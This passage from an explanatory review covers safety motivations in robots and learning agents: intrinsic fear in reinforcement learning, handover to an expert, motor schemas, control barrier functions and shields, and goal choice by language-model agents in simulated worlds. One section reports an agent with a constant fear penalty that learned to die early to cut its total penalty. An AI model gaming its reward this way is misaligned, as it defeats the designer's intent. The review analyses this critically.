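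Lipton and colleagues therefore trained a second network, the fear model, to predict the probability that a catastrophe would follow within a certain number of steps, called the *fear radius*. When a catastrophe happened, the program stored the states just before it as examples of danger and the earlier states as examples of safety. It kept the examples of danger permanently and trained the fear model on equal numbers of each. The first network then learned from this target:

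target = reward + best value expected from the next state − λ × predicted probability of catastrophe

The *fear factor*, λ, determines how much the fear model's predicted probability of catastrophe lowers the target. If λ is 0.5 and the probability is 0.8, the target falls by 0.4.

In one test, the agent earned more reward the higher it stood on a hill, but died if it went over the edge. An ordinary agent learned to stay back from the edge, but later came to always move towards it. With a fear radius of 5 and a fear factor of 40, the agents stopped dying within 14 runs. In another test, the agent had to balance a pole on a cart. A short fear radius sometimes failed because the fear model gave a warning only in the last five moves, when it was too late to save the pole. Lipton and colleagues therefore used a radius of 20.

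Lipton and colleagues also tried three Atari games, counting each lost life as a catastrophe. In *Asteroids*, fear led to higher scores and fewer deaths. In *Freeway*, where a chicken has to cross a road, the agent with fear learned to score and the ordinary agent never did. In *Seaquest*, fear raised the score but not the agent's chances of survival. The researchers suggest that trading lives for points may have been worthwhile.

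They prove that fear reduces the average reward by at most λε if rewards lie between 0 and 1 and the best policy is in danger at most a share ε of the time. With a fear factor λ of 0.5 and 2 per cent of the time in danger, the loss is at most 0.01. With the factor of 40 from the hill example, the limit is 0.8, which guarantees little when rewards only range from 0 to 1. The guarantee also weakens if the job is dangerous, such as when a robot has to clean beside the stairs every day.

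Intrinsic fear protects people only if the designer counts harm to them as a catastrophe. Lipton and colleagues imagine a robot barber that earns more reward for a closer shave, but going slightly closer than the best possible shave is disastrous. To protect the customer, the robot's fear model would have to learn from cuts to the customer rather than damage to the robot. In either case, the robot learns which actions to avoid but gets no explicit goal, such as being in a particular safe place.

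### Can an agent learn fear without being harmed?

An agent with intrinsic fear has to experience catastrophes before it can predict them, but a household robot's first fall down the stairs might destroy it.

One way to reduce accidents is to learn more from each one. *Of Mice and Machines* (2025) compares mice with learning agents that face a predator. To make the agents more cautious, the study had them relearn from stored experiences with a larger share of bad ones, and they did best when half were bad. Lipton and colleagues had earlier replayed catastrophes more often, without a fear model, and found no improvement. The tasks were different, so the results don't necessarily conflict.

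Sanchez, Sahin and colleagues (2025), in *Avoiding Death through Fear Intrinsic Conditioning*, instead used examples to teach an agent what to fear. They gave a memory network 38 short sequences in which an agent approached a fatal spot and 38 in which it did not. The learning agent then received a negative reward whenever the similarity between its last few views and the dangerous sequences passed a threshold.

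The experiments compared this with ordinary learning and with an earlier type of fear that responded to single images and never switched off completely. Each episode ended after 150 steps, or sooner if the agent died. The averages are from five runs of 1,000 episodes.

| Type of fear | Average length of an episode |
|---|---|
| None | 115 steps |
| Single images, always on | 61 steps |
| Sequences, threshold 0.25 | 129 steps |
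| Sequences, threshold 0.60 | 135 steps |
| Sequences, threshold 0.95 | 108 steps |

Constant fear made the agent die sooner. The penalty averaged about 0.49 per step, so it would have totaled about 73 if the agent had survived all 150 steps, but it totaled only about 30 over an average episode of 61 steps. This gave the agent an incentive to end the episode quickly by dying. A designer could avoid this by making the penalty zero in safe places. The designer could instead reward a fall in fear, as Keramati and Gutkin reward a fall in hunger, because constant fear would then carry no penalty.

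With fear of sequences, the agent survived longer at the two lower thresholds. At a threshold of 0.95, it took more risks and, according to Sanchez and colleagues, found its goal more often. But avoiding the fatal spot was not enough for any version to reach the goal regularly. The average task reward was at most 0.001, compared with 0.769 for an earlier method that started from a known good policy.

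### When fear leads to a request for help

An agent can also respond to danger by handing over control. Hu, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Aware Active Learning Enables Continual Improvement in Autonomous Driving*, describe a system called SAGE that does this for a simulated car. A predictive model estimates what will happen next, and SAGE calculates:

fear = β × predicted risk + (1 − β) × uncertainty of the prediction

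Curiosity is the error in the model's latest prediction. It affects how much fear SAGE tolerates:

threshold = highest threshold − recent curiosity × (highest threshold − lowest threshold)

The program scales recent curiosity to lie between 0 and 1. When fear exceeds the threshold, an expert (a person or another program) takes over. The expert keeps control for a short time so that a brief spike in fear doesn't cause constant switching. SAGE then learns from the expert's actions, giving more weight to those it estimates were better than its own.

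Suppose β is 0.5 and the threshold can range from 0.3 to 0.7. If the predicted risk is 0.4 and the uncertainty is 0.6, fear is 0.5. On a familiar road with a curiosity of 0.1, the threshold is 0.66 and SAGE keeps driving. On an unfamiliar road with a curiosity of 0.8, the threshold drops to 0.38 and the expert takes over. Novelty therefore makes SAGE more cautious, whereas Butz and Reif's robot explores a new place before its fear has any influence.

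Hu and colleagues tested SAGE in 100 traffic scenarios based on recordings of real driving, and in versions they had made more dangerous. They compared it with a standard learner and an earlier method that also used fear.

| Method | Collisions, ordinary scenarios | Collisions, more dangerous scenarios |
|---|---|---|
| Standard learner | 21.2% | 43.8% |
| Earlier fear-based method | 12.4% | 29.0% |
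| SAGE | 8.8% | 13.2% |

SAGE had the fewest collisions, but it also learned from an expert's driving, and the other two methods didn't. The comparison therefore doesn't show how much of the improvement came from calling the expert at the right moments. It would be fairer to compare SAGE with a version of SAGE that received the same amount of help at random times.

In these scenarios, SAGE's measure of risk counted any collision and any departure from the road equally, regardless of who might be hurt. The reward was even less suited to protecting people, since it subtracted 1 for a collision but 10 for leaving the road. A car that swerved onto the grass to avoid hitting someone would have received a larger penalty than one that hit them.

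## How does a safety motivation interact with obstacle avoidance?

A safety motivation changes where a robot tries to go, while obstacle avoidance constrains how it moves on the way. If stairs trigger a household robot's safety motivation, the robot may choose the corner behind the sofa as its goal. Obstacle avoidance then steers it around the chairs, as it would on a trip to the charger. The two can conflict, because a sheltered corner is surrounded by surfaces that obstacle avoidance keeps the robot away from.

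Arkin (1989), in *Motor Schema — Based Mobile Robot Navigation*, describes how a robot behaves when it has obstacle avoidance but no goal. HARV, a wheeled research robot with ultrasonic sensors, backed away when a person approached and settled wherever nothing was close enough to repel it. People could herd it anywhere by walking behind it. It avoided obstacles along the way but had no preferred destination. In another test, Arkin gave HARV a constant push at an angle into a wall. It slid along the wall, went around an obstacle and continued towards a staircase.

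A designer can connect a safety motivation to obstacle avoidance in at least four ways.

| Arrangement | How the robot avoids obstacles | What a stronger safety motivation changes |
|---|---|---|
| Independent reflex | It veers away from anything near, whatever its goal | only the destination |
| Adjustable margin | It veers away sooner or later depending on its internal state | the destination and the clearance |
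| Shared value | It scores each possible action for danger and progress together | how much progress it gives up to avoid danger |
| Hard limit | It may not approach an obstacle faster than a set speed | the destination, but never the limit |

### A push against a pull

Arkin built HARV's behaviour from *motor schemas*. Each schema is a small program for one behaviour, such as moving towards a goal or avoiding an obstacle, and outputs an arrow with a direction and a strength. The robot adds the arrows and moves in the resulting direction. Arkin drew on a model of a frog hunting a worm behind a fence, in which the worm attracts the frog and the fence repels it.

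Every obstacle that the robot detects gets its own avoidance schema. Arkin, in *Three-dimensional Motor Schema Based Navigation*, gives the strength of its repulsion:

- if d > S, repulsion = 0
- if R < d ≤ S, repulsion = G × (S − d) ÷ (S − R)
- if d ≤ R, repulsion is infinite

Here d is the robot's distance from the centre of the obstacle and R is the obstacle's radius. S is the *sphere of influence*, the distance at which the obstacle begins to repel the robot. G, the *gain*, is the strength the repulsion reaches at distance R. The schema is an independent reflex because its output does not depend on why the robot is moving. But the robot adds that output to those of other schemas, so a strong enough pull from them can bring it closer to the obstacle.

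This matters when a safety motivation pulls the robot towards a wall. The following numbers are an illustration and don't come from an experiment. Let d be the distance from the wall, R the smallest distance the designer allows, and A a constant pull towards the wall. The robot comes to rest where the push equals the pull:

d = S − (A ÷ G) × (S − R)

With S = 2 m, R = 0.5 m and G = 1, a pull of 0.4 leaves the robot 1.4 m from the wall, and a pull of 0.9 brings it to 0.65 m. Both positions are stable because the push is stronger than the pull if the robot moves closer and weaker if it moves away. With a pull greater than 1, the robot would reach 0.5 m and then probably jitter there, because the push jumps from 1 to infinity at that distance.

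A mildly frightened robot would therefore stop in the open, well short of its shelter. Butz and Reif's maze robot, whose fear drew it to walls and corners, would have had the same problem if the walls had repelled it. The designer could solve this by making S smaller or by placing the goal at a sheltered point just outside the obstacle's sphere of influence.

Likhachev and Arkin tested a safety motivation of this kind together with obstacle avoidance, although they pulled the robot towards a home base and not a wall. The pull is the product of four numbers:

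pull = maximum × bond × discomfort × distance factor

The bond measures how well the base serves the robot's needs, and the discomfort term grows as the robot's comfort falls. The distance factor is 0 inside a safe zone around the base, rises linearly across a surrounding comfort zone, and stays at 1 beyond it. A robot halfway across the comfort zone has a distance factor of 0.5.

In simulated three-minute explorations, a robot without the pull averaged more than 20 m from its base. With the pull it stayed closer, and the less comfortable it was, the closer it stayed. This held in both open and cluttered surroundings. Likhachev and Arkin then ran a real robot among chairs for five minutes at a time, with a potted tree as its base and a comfort zone of 3 m. It explored as far as some tables at the highest comfort level but never reached the nearest chairs at the lowest.

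The experiments are fair evidence that attraction to safety and repulsion from obstacles can work together. They don't test whether a robot can tell when to be afraid, because Likhachev and Arkin set the comfort level by hand and kept it constant during each run.

### Should a frightened robot keep a wider margin?

A robot's internal state can also alter how it avoids obstacles. In a separate paper, Arkin (1989) proposed *homeostatic control*, modelled on the hormone system of mammals. Internal sensors monitor the robot's fuel, temperature and other conditions, and their readings influence how it navigates. In simulation, the robot replanned its path in response to changes in these readings as well as to what it sensed in its surroundings.

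In a later review, *Moving Up the Food Chain*, Arkin explains that motivations in this approach alter the parameters of behaviours. For motor schemas, the obvious parameters are the gains and the spheres of influence. An overheating robot could increase G or S for a radiator, and a robot short of fuel could increase the gain of its pull towards the charger or accept smaller margins to shorten the trip. In the wall example with a pull of 0.4, doubling G would move the resting point from 1.4 m to 1.7 m, and increasing S to 3 m would move it to 2 m.

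Arkin's simulations support the idea that internal readings can change a robot's path. To find out whether the new path is safer, a designer could count how often the robot overheats or runs out of fuel with and without the adjustment.

Widening every margin in response to fear would sometimes be a mistake. A robot under a shelf that is about to fall should be willing to brush past a chair to escape. Its fear should widen the margin around the shelf and perhaps narrow the margin around the chair. A single fear variable that multiplies every gain can't do this, because the right change to each margin depends on what the robot is afraid of.

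The margin can also depend on how sure the robot is that an obstacle exists. In Arkin's motor-schema simulations, an obstacle repelled the robot only once the robot was more than 50 per cent certain that it existed. The obstacle's sphere of influence then grew with that certainty, up to a maximum. Arkin recommends reacting to potentially fatal events even when the robot is very uncertain. A safety motivation could therefore act by lowering the certainty threshold, so that when the motivation is strong, the robot would steer around a shadow that it would normally drive through.

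In other designs, fear determines which behaviour dominates and doesn't change the margins. Arkin describes a six-legged robot, based on a praying mantis, that treated green objects as predators and certain orange ones as prey. Its hunger rose steadily, but its fear stayed at zero until a predator came into view, then jumped to a high fixed value. The robot stood still while the predator was visible and went to the prey once someone had removed the predator. Fear dropped to zero as soon as the predator was out of sight, so a household robot with this design would stop responding to a dog that had walked behind the sofa.

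Margins that change with the robot's state can make its route unstable. Howard (2025), in *The Irrational Machine*, describes a robot with a short, risky route and a long, safe one. A near miss increases the weight the robot gives to risk, so it turns towards the safe route. The weight then fades and the robot turns back, although nothing on the map has changed. Howard calls this *policy oscillation* and proposes smoothing sudden changes in the weight and adding hysteresis.

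### One score for danger and progress

Reflexes respond to where obstacles are now. Blum, Winfield and Hafner (2018), in *Simulation-Based Internal Models for Safer Robots*, gave a small wheeled robot a simulation of itself and its surroundings, so that it could respond to where things were going to be. About twice a second, the program goes through these steps:

1. It lists possible destinations near the robot.
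2. It simulates the robot heading for each one, along with the movements of the other robots nearby. The simulation includes their reactions to the walls and to each other.
3. It labels a destination dangerous if another robot would come within 22 cm.
4. It starts with a score for how well each destination serves the task, and adjusts the score if the destination is dangerous.
5. It sends the robot towards the destination with the best score.

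As Robohub's *Simulation-based internal models for safer robots* (2018) points out, the best choice is sometimes to stand still.

Safety and the task contribute to a single value through a weighted sum, so a large enough gain for the task can outweigh the danger. Blum and colleagues note that a program could instead keep separate values for the safety of the robot, other robots and people. A designer could then let the robot risk its own safety to make progress on the task without letting it risk a person's safety.

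The robot had to cross a corridor 2.2 m long and 1 m wide while five other robots moved around in it. Blum and colleagues compared it with a robot that drove straight for the far end and used infrared sensors to avoid collisions. They ran 54 pairs of trials with real robots and 88 in simulation, with both runs in each pair starting from the same positions.

| | Time with another robot within 22 cm | Distance travelled | Time to cross |
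|---|---|---|---|
| Real robot, reflex only | 25.2% | 1.93 m | 19.6 s |
| Real robot, internal simulation | 2.0% | 2.65 m | 31.6 s |
| Simulated robot, reflex only | 22.3% | 1.93 m | 25.3 s |
| Simulated robot, internal simulation | 0.3% | 2.45 m | 35.8 s |

The internal simulation greatly reduced the time spent close to other robots, but the real robot took 61 per cent longer to cross and travelled 37 per cent farther. Robohub calls these increases relatively small, though they could matter a great deal for a hospital porter robot making an urgent delivery.

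The comparison is also biased towards the internal simulation. The simpler robot avoided actual collisions, but its infrared reflex worked only within a few centimetres, so nothing in its program kept it 22 cm away. A fairer comparison would have used a reflex with a longer range, such as a motor schema with a sphere of influence of 22 cm or more.

The smarter robot also got almost exact positions for every robot from a motion-capture system, and its simulation contained the other robots' own control program. A household robot would have to estimate a toddler's position from a camera and guess what the toddler was about to do.

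Blum and colleagues kept the infrared reflex active while the robot moved toward the destination its internal simulation had picked, so the reflex could still turn it aside. This combination makes sense because the two fail in different circumstances. The infrared sensors still work when a prediction is wrong, and a robot that looks several seconds ahead needs to swerve at the last moment less often.

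### A limit that no drive can override

With motor schemas or a shared value, a stronger drive can bring the robot closer to danger. A *control barrier function* prevents this by limiting the commands that any drive can give. For a robot approaching a wall, the rule can be:

speed towards the wall ≤ α × (d − d_min)

Here d is the distance to the wall, d_min is the smallest distance allowed, and α determines how sharply the robot has to slow down. The barrier function is d − d_min, which is positive as long as the robot has room to spare. The rule is that this spare room may not shrink faster than α times its current size. A small program between the drives and the motors checks each command and replaces any that breaks the rule with the nearest command that doesn't.

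The table shows an example with d_min = 0.5 m and α = 1 per second. One robot has a weak drive that would move it towards the wall at 0.4 m/s, and the other has a strong drive that would move it at 0.9 m/s.

| Distance from wall | Highest speed allowed | Speed with weak drive | Speed with strong drive |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.0 m | 1.5 m/s | 0.4 m/s | 0.9 m/s |
| 1.4 m | 0.9 m/s | 0.4 m/s | 0.9 m/s |
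| 0.9 m | 0.4 m/s | 0.4 m/s | 0.4 m/s |
| 0.6 m | 0.1 m/s | 0.1 m/s | 0.1 m/s |
| 0.5 m | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Both robots approach 0.5 m from the obstacle without passing it, and the stronger drive only makes the approach faster. With motor schemas, the weakly driven robot would have stopped at 1.4 m, because the repulsion begins to oppose it at 2 m. The barrier doesn't affect that robot until it is 0.9 m from the obstacle, so a mildly frightened robot can still reach its shelter.

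The guarantee depends on the robot knowing its distance from the wall and being able to slow down when the rule requires it. HARV needed two to three seconds to collect and interpret one set of ultrasonic readings. Suppose a robot measures its distance only every two seconds and obeys the rule with α = 1. At 1 m from the wall it may travel at 0.5 m/s, so it would hit the wall after two seconds. With α = 0.5, it would travel at 0.25 m/s and be exactly 0.5 m from the wall at the next reading. In general, α must be no greater than 1 divided by the time between readings, so a robot with slow sensors has to move slowly. HARV moved at only about 0.1 m/s, and it still swayed from side to side in narrow spaces because its readings were out of date.

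Moving obstacles make the rule harder to satisfy. If a person walks towards the robot at 1 m/s, the gap shrinks even when the robot stands still. With α = 1 and the person 1 m away, the gap may shrink at 0.5 m/s at most, so the robot has to back away at 0.5 m/s. If a wall is right behind it, no command satisfies both limits, and the designer has to decide in advance which limit the robot may break.

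A hard limit cannot replace a safety motivation. A robot that stays still under a shelf that is starting to tip is obeying its speed limit. It needs a safety motivation to give it the goal of moving away, and the limit then keeps it from hitting the furniture as it leaves. Similarly, in Reverdy and colleagues' wheeled robot, blended drives set a target and a laser scanner restricted the robot to the free space nearby.

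Learning systems can enforce a hard limit with a *shield*, a program that checks a learned controller's commands and blocks those it classifies as unsafe. *Transformer-based human-motion forecasting coupled with safe reinforcement learning for telepresence robot co-navigation* combines a shield with forecasts of where people will walk. In a simulated hospital ward, a robot with this combination reached its goal in a shorter median time and with a larger median clearance than one using a standard reactive method. Safety therefore doesn't always slow a robot down, perhaps because forecasting people's movements helps it avoid situations where it has to stop. But the two robots differed in both forecasting and shielding, so the comparison doesn't show how much the shield contributed.

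### Freezing

A robot that adds pushes and pulls can stop in a place where they cancel out. In Arkin's example, a robot has to move ahead, stay on the sidewalk and avoid obstacles. When something blocks the whole sidewalk, the robot slows down and stops. Arkin's solution is for the stay-on-path schema to reduce its own gain when it detects that the robot has stopped. The robot then goes around on the grass, and the gain returns to normal. In a hallway the same schema must not reduce its gain, because the robot would drive into the wall. Instead, the robot stops and requests another route from its planner.

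Koren and Borenstein (1991), in *Potential Field Methods and Their Inherent Limitations for Mobile Robot Navigation*, argue from a mathematical analysis that steering by attraction and repulsion has substantial inherent problems. If they are right, a designer can't expect to remove all these problems by tuning the gains.

A safety motivation that widens the margins can make freezing more likely. Suppose a doorway is 0.8 m wide, with G = 1, R = 0.2 m for each doorpost and a forward pull of 1. If S is 1 m, the two posts together push the robot back by at most about 0.77 as it approaches along the middle, so it gets through. If fear doubles S to 2 m, the push reaches 1.19 and the robot stops about 0.9 m from the doorway. If the robot was trying to leave a dangerous room, the wider margin would keep it there. This example is invented, but HARV also had trouble with doors. Arkin got good results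 only after choosing the angle of approach with some care, along with a gain of 1.3 for moving ahead, a gain of 0.7 for avoiding obstacles and a sphere of influence of 2.5 feet.

Blum and colleagues explain that a robot that predicts danger can freeze if it looks too far ahead, because almost every action leads to some danger if the simulation runs for long enough. They limited their robot's simulations to between 7.5 and 15 seconds. When a simulation ended in danger, the program shortened it by 20 per cent and ran it again. When it ended safely, the next one could be 50 per cent longer. This keeps the robot moving, but the robot sometimes goes ahead with an action because the shortened simulation stops before the danger appears.

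Howard describes another cause of inaction, in which several reasonable rules combine to keep the robot still. A safety check forbids slightly risky squares, a deadline penalises detours, and an energy rule discourages starting from rest. Each time the robot makes a plan, waiting then looks slightly better than moving. Howard proposes that after a fixed time without movement, the robot should take the best safe step and keep going for several steps. The penalty for standing still could also rise until the robot moves. Howard suggests an exception when the predicted risk is too high, but doesn't test these proposals.

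Waiting is sometimes the right response to an obstacle. When the robot HARV came to a closed door at the end of a hall, it rocked back and forth until the door opened, then went through. Arkin usually sets a time limit, after which the robot's planner looks for another route. This seems better than forcing the robot to take a step, since it can change its plan without first moving towards the danger. Arkin also describes adding a small random movement to free a robot stuck where the forces steering it balance. That would be risky at the top of a staircase unless a hard limit still applied.

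### Detours and flat batteries

Avoiding danger uses energy, and a robot can avoid so much that it fails to reach its charger. Suppose a planner adds a penalty for danger to the length of each route:

cost = length + fear × exposure to danger

Suppose a robot takes the route to its charger with the lowest score, which is the length in meters plus fear times exposure. The direct route is 10 m long and passes the stairs, with an exposure of 8. A route through the other rooms is 25 m long and has no exposure, so it scores 25. If fear is 1, the direct route scores 18 and the robot takes it. If fear is 2, the direct route scores 26, so the robot takes the longer route. But if the battery has only enough charge for 20 m, the robot will then stop 5 m short of the charger.

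The formula treats a flat battery as just a slightly higher penalty. A better planner would first rule out every route the battery can't cover, as Coddington's second design for the Mars rover did, and then compare the danger of the routes that remain. If the only route left passes the stairs, the robot can take it slowly, with a hard limit on how close it gets to the edge. If even that is unacceptable, the robot should stop while it still has enough power to call its owner.

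A robot can also run out of power beside its charger, because obstacle avoidance may treat the charger as an obstacle. With the same values of S, R and G as in the wall example, a hunger of 0.4 would leave the robot 1.4 m from its charger. Greater hunger would bring it closer, but never within 0.5 m, so it couldn't make contact. A barrier with d_min = 0.5 m would also prevent contact. Even a limit that overrides every drive therefore has to take the robot's goals into account. The designer has to make an exception for docking, for example by reducing d_min to zero for the charger alone and requiring a very low speed.

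### Fear that outlasts the danger

Obstacle avoidance usually ends when the obstacle is gone. In Arkin's system, the robot removes an obstacle's avoidance schema once the obstacle is out of sensor range. A learned fear can last much longer because it depends on memory.

Howard studied this in a simulated world of 10 by 10 squares containing food, poisonous food and impassable rocks. The agent could see all the food but didn't know which was poisonous. When it got hungry, a planner searched for the route to food with the lowest total weight. Each move added 1, and squares with bad memories added more. The agent recorded bad memories where it ate poison or found little or no food. After the agent ate an item, the program removed it and put new food at a random place, so a bad memory could keep the agent away from squares that were no longer more dangerous than the others.

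In the first of Howard's two cases, the agent took 12 moves to reach food it could have reached in 10. The route had a total cost of about 20.2, with 12 for the moves and 8.2 for bad memories. In the second, it took 5 moves to one piece of food when another was only 4 moves away. Howard calls this a phobia and emphasises that the agent chose the longer route decisively. By the agent's own calculation, that route had the lower cost.

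The detours were small, and neither avoided the bad memories altogether. In the first case, the memories along the chosen route added up to 5.0 before weighting, compared with 5.8 on the shorter route. The two cases show that a remembered harm can lengthen a route even when the agent can see the whole map, but not how often this happens, how long the fear lasts, or whether it ever makes the agent miss a meal.

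Such a fear can last because an agent that stays away from a place gets no new evidence about it. If a household robot once caught its wheel in the fringe of a rug that the owner has since thrown away, the robot will learn that the rug is gone only by going back to that part of the floor or looking at it from a distance.

A designer could make bad memories fade, but the rate should depend on how likely the danger is to have changed, so the memory of a staircase should fade slowly and that of a toy on the floor quickly. If the penalty for a square halves every 100 steps, a penalty of 8 falls to 1 after 300 steps, and the robot will soon cross the square again. If the square has stairs, they will be as dangerous as before, and the robot could fall again, like Lipton and colleagues' forgetful agents.

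Howard suggests that an agent also needs to test its fears by deliberately trying options it has come to avoid, and should lower its estimate of a risk when the expected harm repeatedly fails to occur. Howard proposes finding lasting fears with a program that evolves difficult test worlds and keeps those in which the agent wastes the most time and energy or is slowest to help someone. Howard leaves correcting the underlying faults largely to future work.

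A hard limit could make such tests safer when the danger is a collision. The robot could approach a cabinet that once fell over, slow down as the limit requires, and check from half a metre away whether someone has fixed it to the wall. But a cabinet taller than half a metre could still hit the robot if it fell again, so the designer would have to base the distance on the hazard as well as the size of the robot's wheels.

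## Do language-model agents choose goals when nobody assigns one?

A language model is a program that predicts the next piece of text from the text before it. *On the Creativity of AI Agents* (Franceschelli and Musolesi, 2026) describes how developers turn one into an agent by running it in a loop. At each step, a surrounding program gives the model the user's prompt, the latest observation and a summary of earlier steps. The model writes some reasoning and a command, and the surrounding program carries out the command and adds the result to the next step's input. Unless a designer adds one, the loop has no variable that, like hunger, rises while a need goes unmet.

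A language model has learned from an enormous amount of writing by people who had goals, so it can produce a plausible goal for almost any character in almost any situation. Developers usually train it further to give answers that people rate highly, which may also make it favour some goals over others. If a household robot run by a language model does something nobody asked for, the goal could have come from the prompt, from added code or from the trained model.

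| Source of the goal | What the designer supplies | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt | a request to choose goals, or a character who would have some | the prompt describes a robot that loves exploring, and the robot goes to the attic |
| Coded module | drives or weights that a program uses to compare goals | the program gives tidiness a high weight, and the robot cleans the kitchen |
| Trained model | neither | the robot knows only how to operate its body, and it starts sorting the bookshelf |

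The last case is hard to arrange because a model does nothing until a program gives it some text, and almost any text hints at what to do.

### What was Eko told?

In *Is this machine playing?*, Cloos, Norelli and colleagues (2026) put language-model agents on a simulated island with no task, score or reward. The island had flat-topped hills, twelve cubes, a rock and a ring. Each agent received a written description of every object and could walk, jump, stop, and pick up, place and throw objects. In the main experiment, 13 agents running on Claude Opus 4.7 each spent 30 hours on their own copy of the island. Every hour, the program reset the island and cleared the agent's conversation, but the agent kept its written notes.

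No instruction named an activity, but several encouraged Eko to explore and investigate. A file called SOUL.md included the lines "You are naturally curious. You get bored easily" and described Eko as loving exploration and learning. Eko's note template called for the evidence for each hypothesis and what would confirm or refute it, which is close to an instruction to run experiments.

Eko also couldn't stop. The model often signalled that it had finished, and each time it received an automatic message: "Please don't stop. Just continue doing whatever you want to do." Cloos and colleagues introduced the hourly resets partly because agents became less active after a few hours and often fell into idling loops. Left alone, Eko would probably have stopped early on, so the experiment shows what the model does when it is repeatedly prompted to continue.

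According to Cloos and colleagues, *LLM Agents Beyond Utility*, a 2025 paper by Nachkov, Wang and Van Gool, describes the earlier design closest to Eko's. That agent also keeps its memory in files, but it works in a digital workspace without a body, and its program includes a step that prompts it to propose its own task. An agent told to propose a task will normally propose one, so the resulting goal is weak evidence of what it would have done without that instruction. Eko's automatic message called only for more activity. Eko could have complied by wandering about, so the projects it organised are more informative.

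### Thirty hours on the island

The agents built towers, climbed hills, drew pictures with cubes and invented sports. One placed the ring on a hill as a basketball hoop, and later arranged cubes as bowling pins and threw the rock at them. Another drew a figure every hour for 25 hours, checking its notes for shapes it had not made yet. It never climbed onto a raised platform. Some agents rested, answering the automatic message with a single full stop.

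Some of these activities had explicit goals. One agent placed eight cubes in a ring around a monument and tried to hop around the ring without touching the ground. Another, Eko, recorded a "50-cycle juggling marathon", then checked the timings and found that the cube had never really left its hands. It cancelled the record and tried again under stricter rules. Eko invented both the goal and the test, whereas the goals and tests for CURIOUS, a simulated robot arm, were written by its designers.

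Cloos and colleagues call this behaviour play because the agents made up rules, repeated activities with variations, pretended objects were something else and pursued activities for their own sake. They take no position on whether Eko enjoyed any of it.

To test how much the curious character mattered, the researchers ran five more agents on the same model without SOUL.md and cut the added instructions to little more than where to keep files and how to operate the body. These agents' range of activities was not clearly different. Agents on two other models, GPT-5.5 and Kimi K2.6, did much less even with SOUL.md. Only one of the five GPT-5.5 agents recorded building a tower, and none of the five Kimi agents recorded making a pattern on the ground. The GPT-5.5 agents spent more of their time resting or working on their files.

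This is the best evidence that some of Eko's goals came from the trained model and not from the description of its character. However, the five agents without SOUL.md still had the notes template, and five agents are too few to rule out a moderate difference. The other two models also ran in different coding assistants, each with its own standard instructions, so the contrast may not be due only to the models.

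### What did the agents learn?

After the 30 hours, Cloos and colleagues gave each agent four goals it had not been told to prepare for, and an hour to work on each. They compared these agents with 13 new agents that used the same model but had empty notes.

| Assigned goal | After 30 hours | Newcomers |
|---|---|---|
| Build towers of five cubes | 8 of 13 built more than two | 2 of 13 built more than two |
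| Put objects on the Spire | 10.3 objects on average | 3.5 objects on average |
| Throw a cube onto the Spire without climbing | 10 of 13 succeeded | fewer than half succeeded |
| Build the tallest single tower | similar | similar |

If experience made no difference, chance would produce a gap as large as the one in the first row about 4 per cent of the time. Twelve cubes make only two towers of five. To build a third, an agent had to know that throwing the rock hard enough creates new cubes, which almost all the experienced agents had discovered.

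The researchers then edited the notes. When they removed every mention of the rock technique from one agent's files, its average fell from six towers to two, while its scores on the other three goals did not change. Another agent had wrongly written that placing cubes was an unreliable way to stack them, and it built taller towers after the researchers deleted that note. A third had learned to throw cubes mid-jump, which adds the speed of the jump to the cube. Without this technique in its notes, it took 19 minutes to land a cube on the Spire instead of 60 seconds. The researchers had not known that the simulator allowed such throws, because an AI coding assistant had added the rule while writing the island's program.

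These edits are strong evidence that the agents learned useful techniques and stored them in their notes. They are weaker evidence that choosing their own goals helped, because the newcomers had no experience. A fairer comparison would include agents that had spent 30 hours on assigned tasks. The edits also changed the agents' abilities rather than their goals, since an agent that has forgotten how to make cubes may still want to build towers.

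### What one paragraph can change

*TerraLingua* (2026) describes a harsher world, in which language-model agents had to eat to survive. Twenty agents started on a 50-by-50 grid with 50 units of energy each. Agents lost one unit per step and died when they ran out of energy or after 100 steps, whichever came first. They could collect food, give or steal energy, reproduce, send messages and leave texts, called artifacts, for others to find. Each run lasted up to 3,000 steps but ended early if every agent died.

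The experiments varied the last paragraph of the agents' instructions. The minimal version included the words "You have no set goal and are free to choose your own goals" and suggested some goals, including exploring, surviving, cooperating and fighting. The creative version described the agent as driven by a desire to create and innovate, and encouraged it to take risks. The no-motivation version left the paragraph out. The table gives averages over five runs of each version.

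| Last paragraph | How long the population lasted | Artifacts per agent |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1,590 steps | 2.3 |
| Minimal | 1,671 steps | 5.3 |
| Creative | 108 steps | 9.6 |

The minimal paragraph more than doubled the number of artifacts per agent and hardly affected how long the population survived. The creative paragraph nearly doubled the number again, but the population died out early, after 108 steps, only slightly longer than the 100-step maximum lifespan of a single agent. Agents given this paragraph rarely looked for food, and only about one in 55 reproduced.

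Without the paragraph, the agents still looked for food, reproduced and built on each other's artifacts. But the remaining instructions still gave them motivation by calling each agent a living being and explaining how it would die. Each agent also had a list of personality traits, such as curiosity, dominance and a strong or weak urge to reproduce, which the instructions said determined how it acted. Another version removed the traits but kept the minimal paragraph. No version removed both, so the experiments can't show what these agents would have done without either.

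The comparison does show how easily a prompt can change an agent's priorities. Removing SOUL.md had little visible effect on Eko, whereas one paragraph transformed these agents' behaviour. The difference might come from the models, since *TerraLingua* used a fairly small one with 32 billion parameters. It might also come from the worlds, since Eko could draw all day without giving anything up, while an agent in TerraLingua that spent a step writing had one less step for finding food.

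### A household agent with seven values

A designer can also keep the motivations outside the language model. ValuePlanner, the simulated household agent in *Bridging Values and Behavior*, has seven values based on the ten in psychologist Shalom Schwartz's theory of human values. The designers dropped power, tradition and universalism, which seemed to apply little to an agent living alone. They split security into bodily security and an orderly environment, and merged benevolence and conformity into stewardship, or care for the home. They kept hedonism, stimulation and achievement. The last value, enrichment, partly replaces self-direction and covers doing everyday things with care, such as tidying a room before relaxing in it.

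Each agent has a fixed weight for each value, and it tries to maximise:

total value = sum over steps of (w₁ × gain in value 1 + … + w₇ × gain in value 7)

Suppose an agent has a weight of 0.8 for stewardship and 0.2 for hedonism. Cleaning the kitchen would add 5 to stewardship, and playing a game would add 6 to hedonism. Cleaning is then worth 4 and the game 1.2, so the agent cleans. With the weights reversed, cleaning is worth 1 and the game 4.8, so the agent plays. This is a weighted sum like CLARION's balance of interests, but the weights don't rise when the agent neglects a value. The agent's behavior varies because the gains depend on the situation and shrink with repetition, so wiping a clean table again adds almost nothing.

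ValuePlanner chooses and pursues its goals in four stages:

1. A language model proposes a list of goals, each a lasting state such as a cup being full of water.
2. A second prompt has the model criticise the list and look for one that would add more value. The main experiments used four rounds of criticism.
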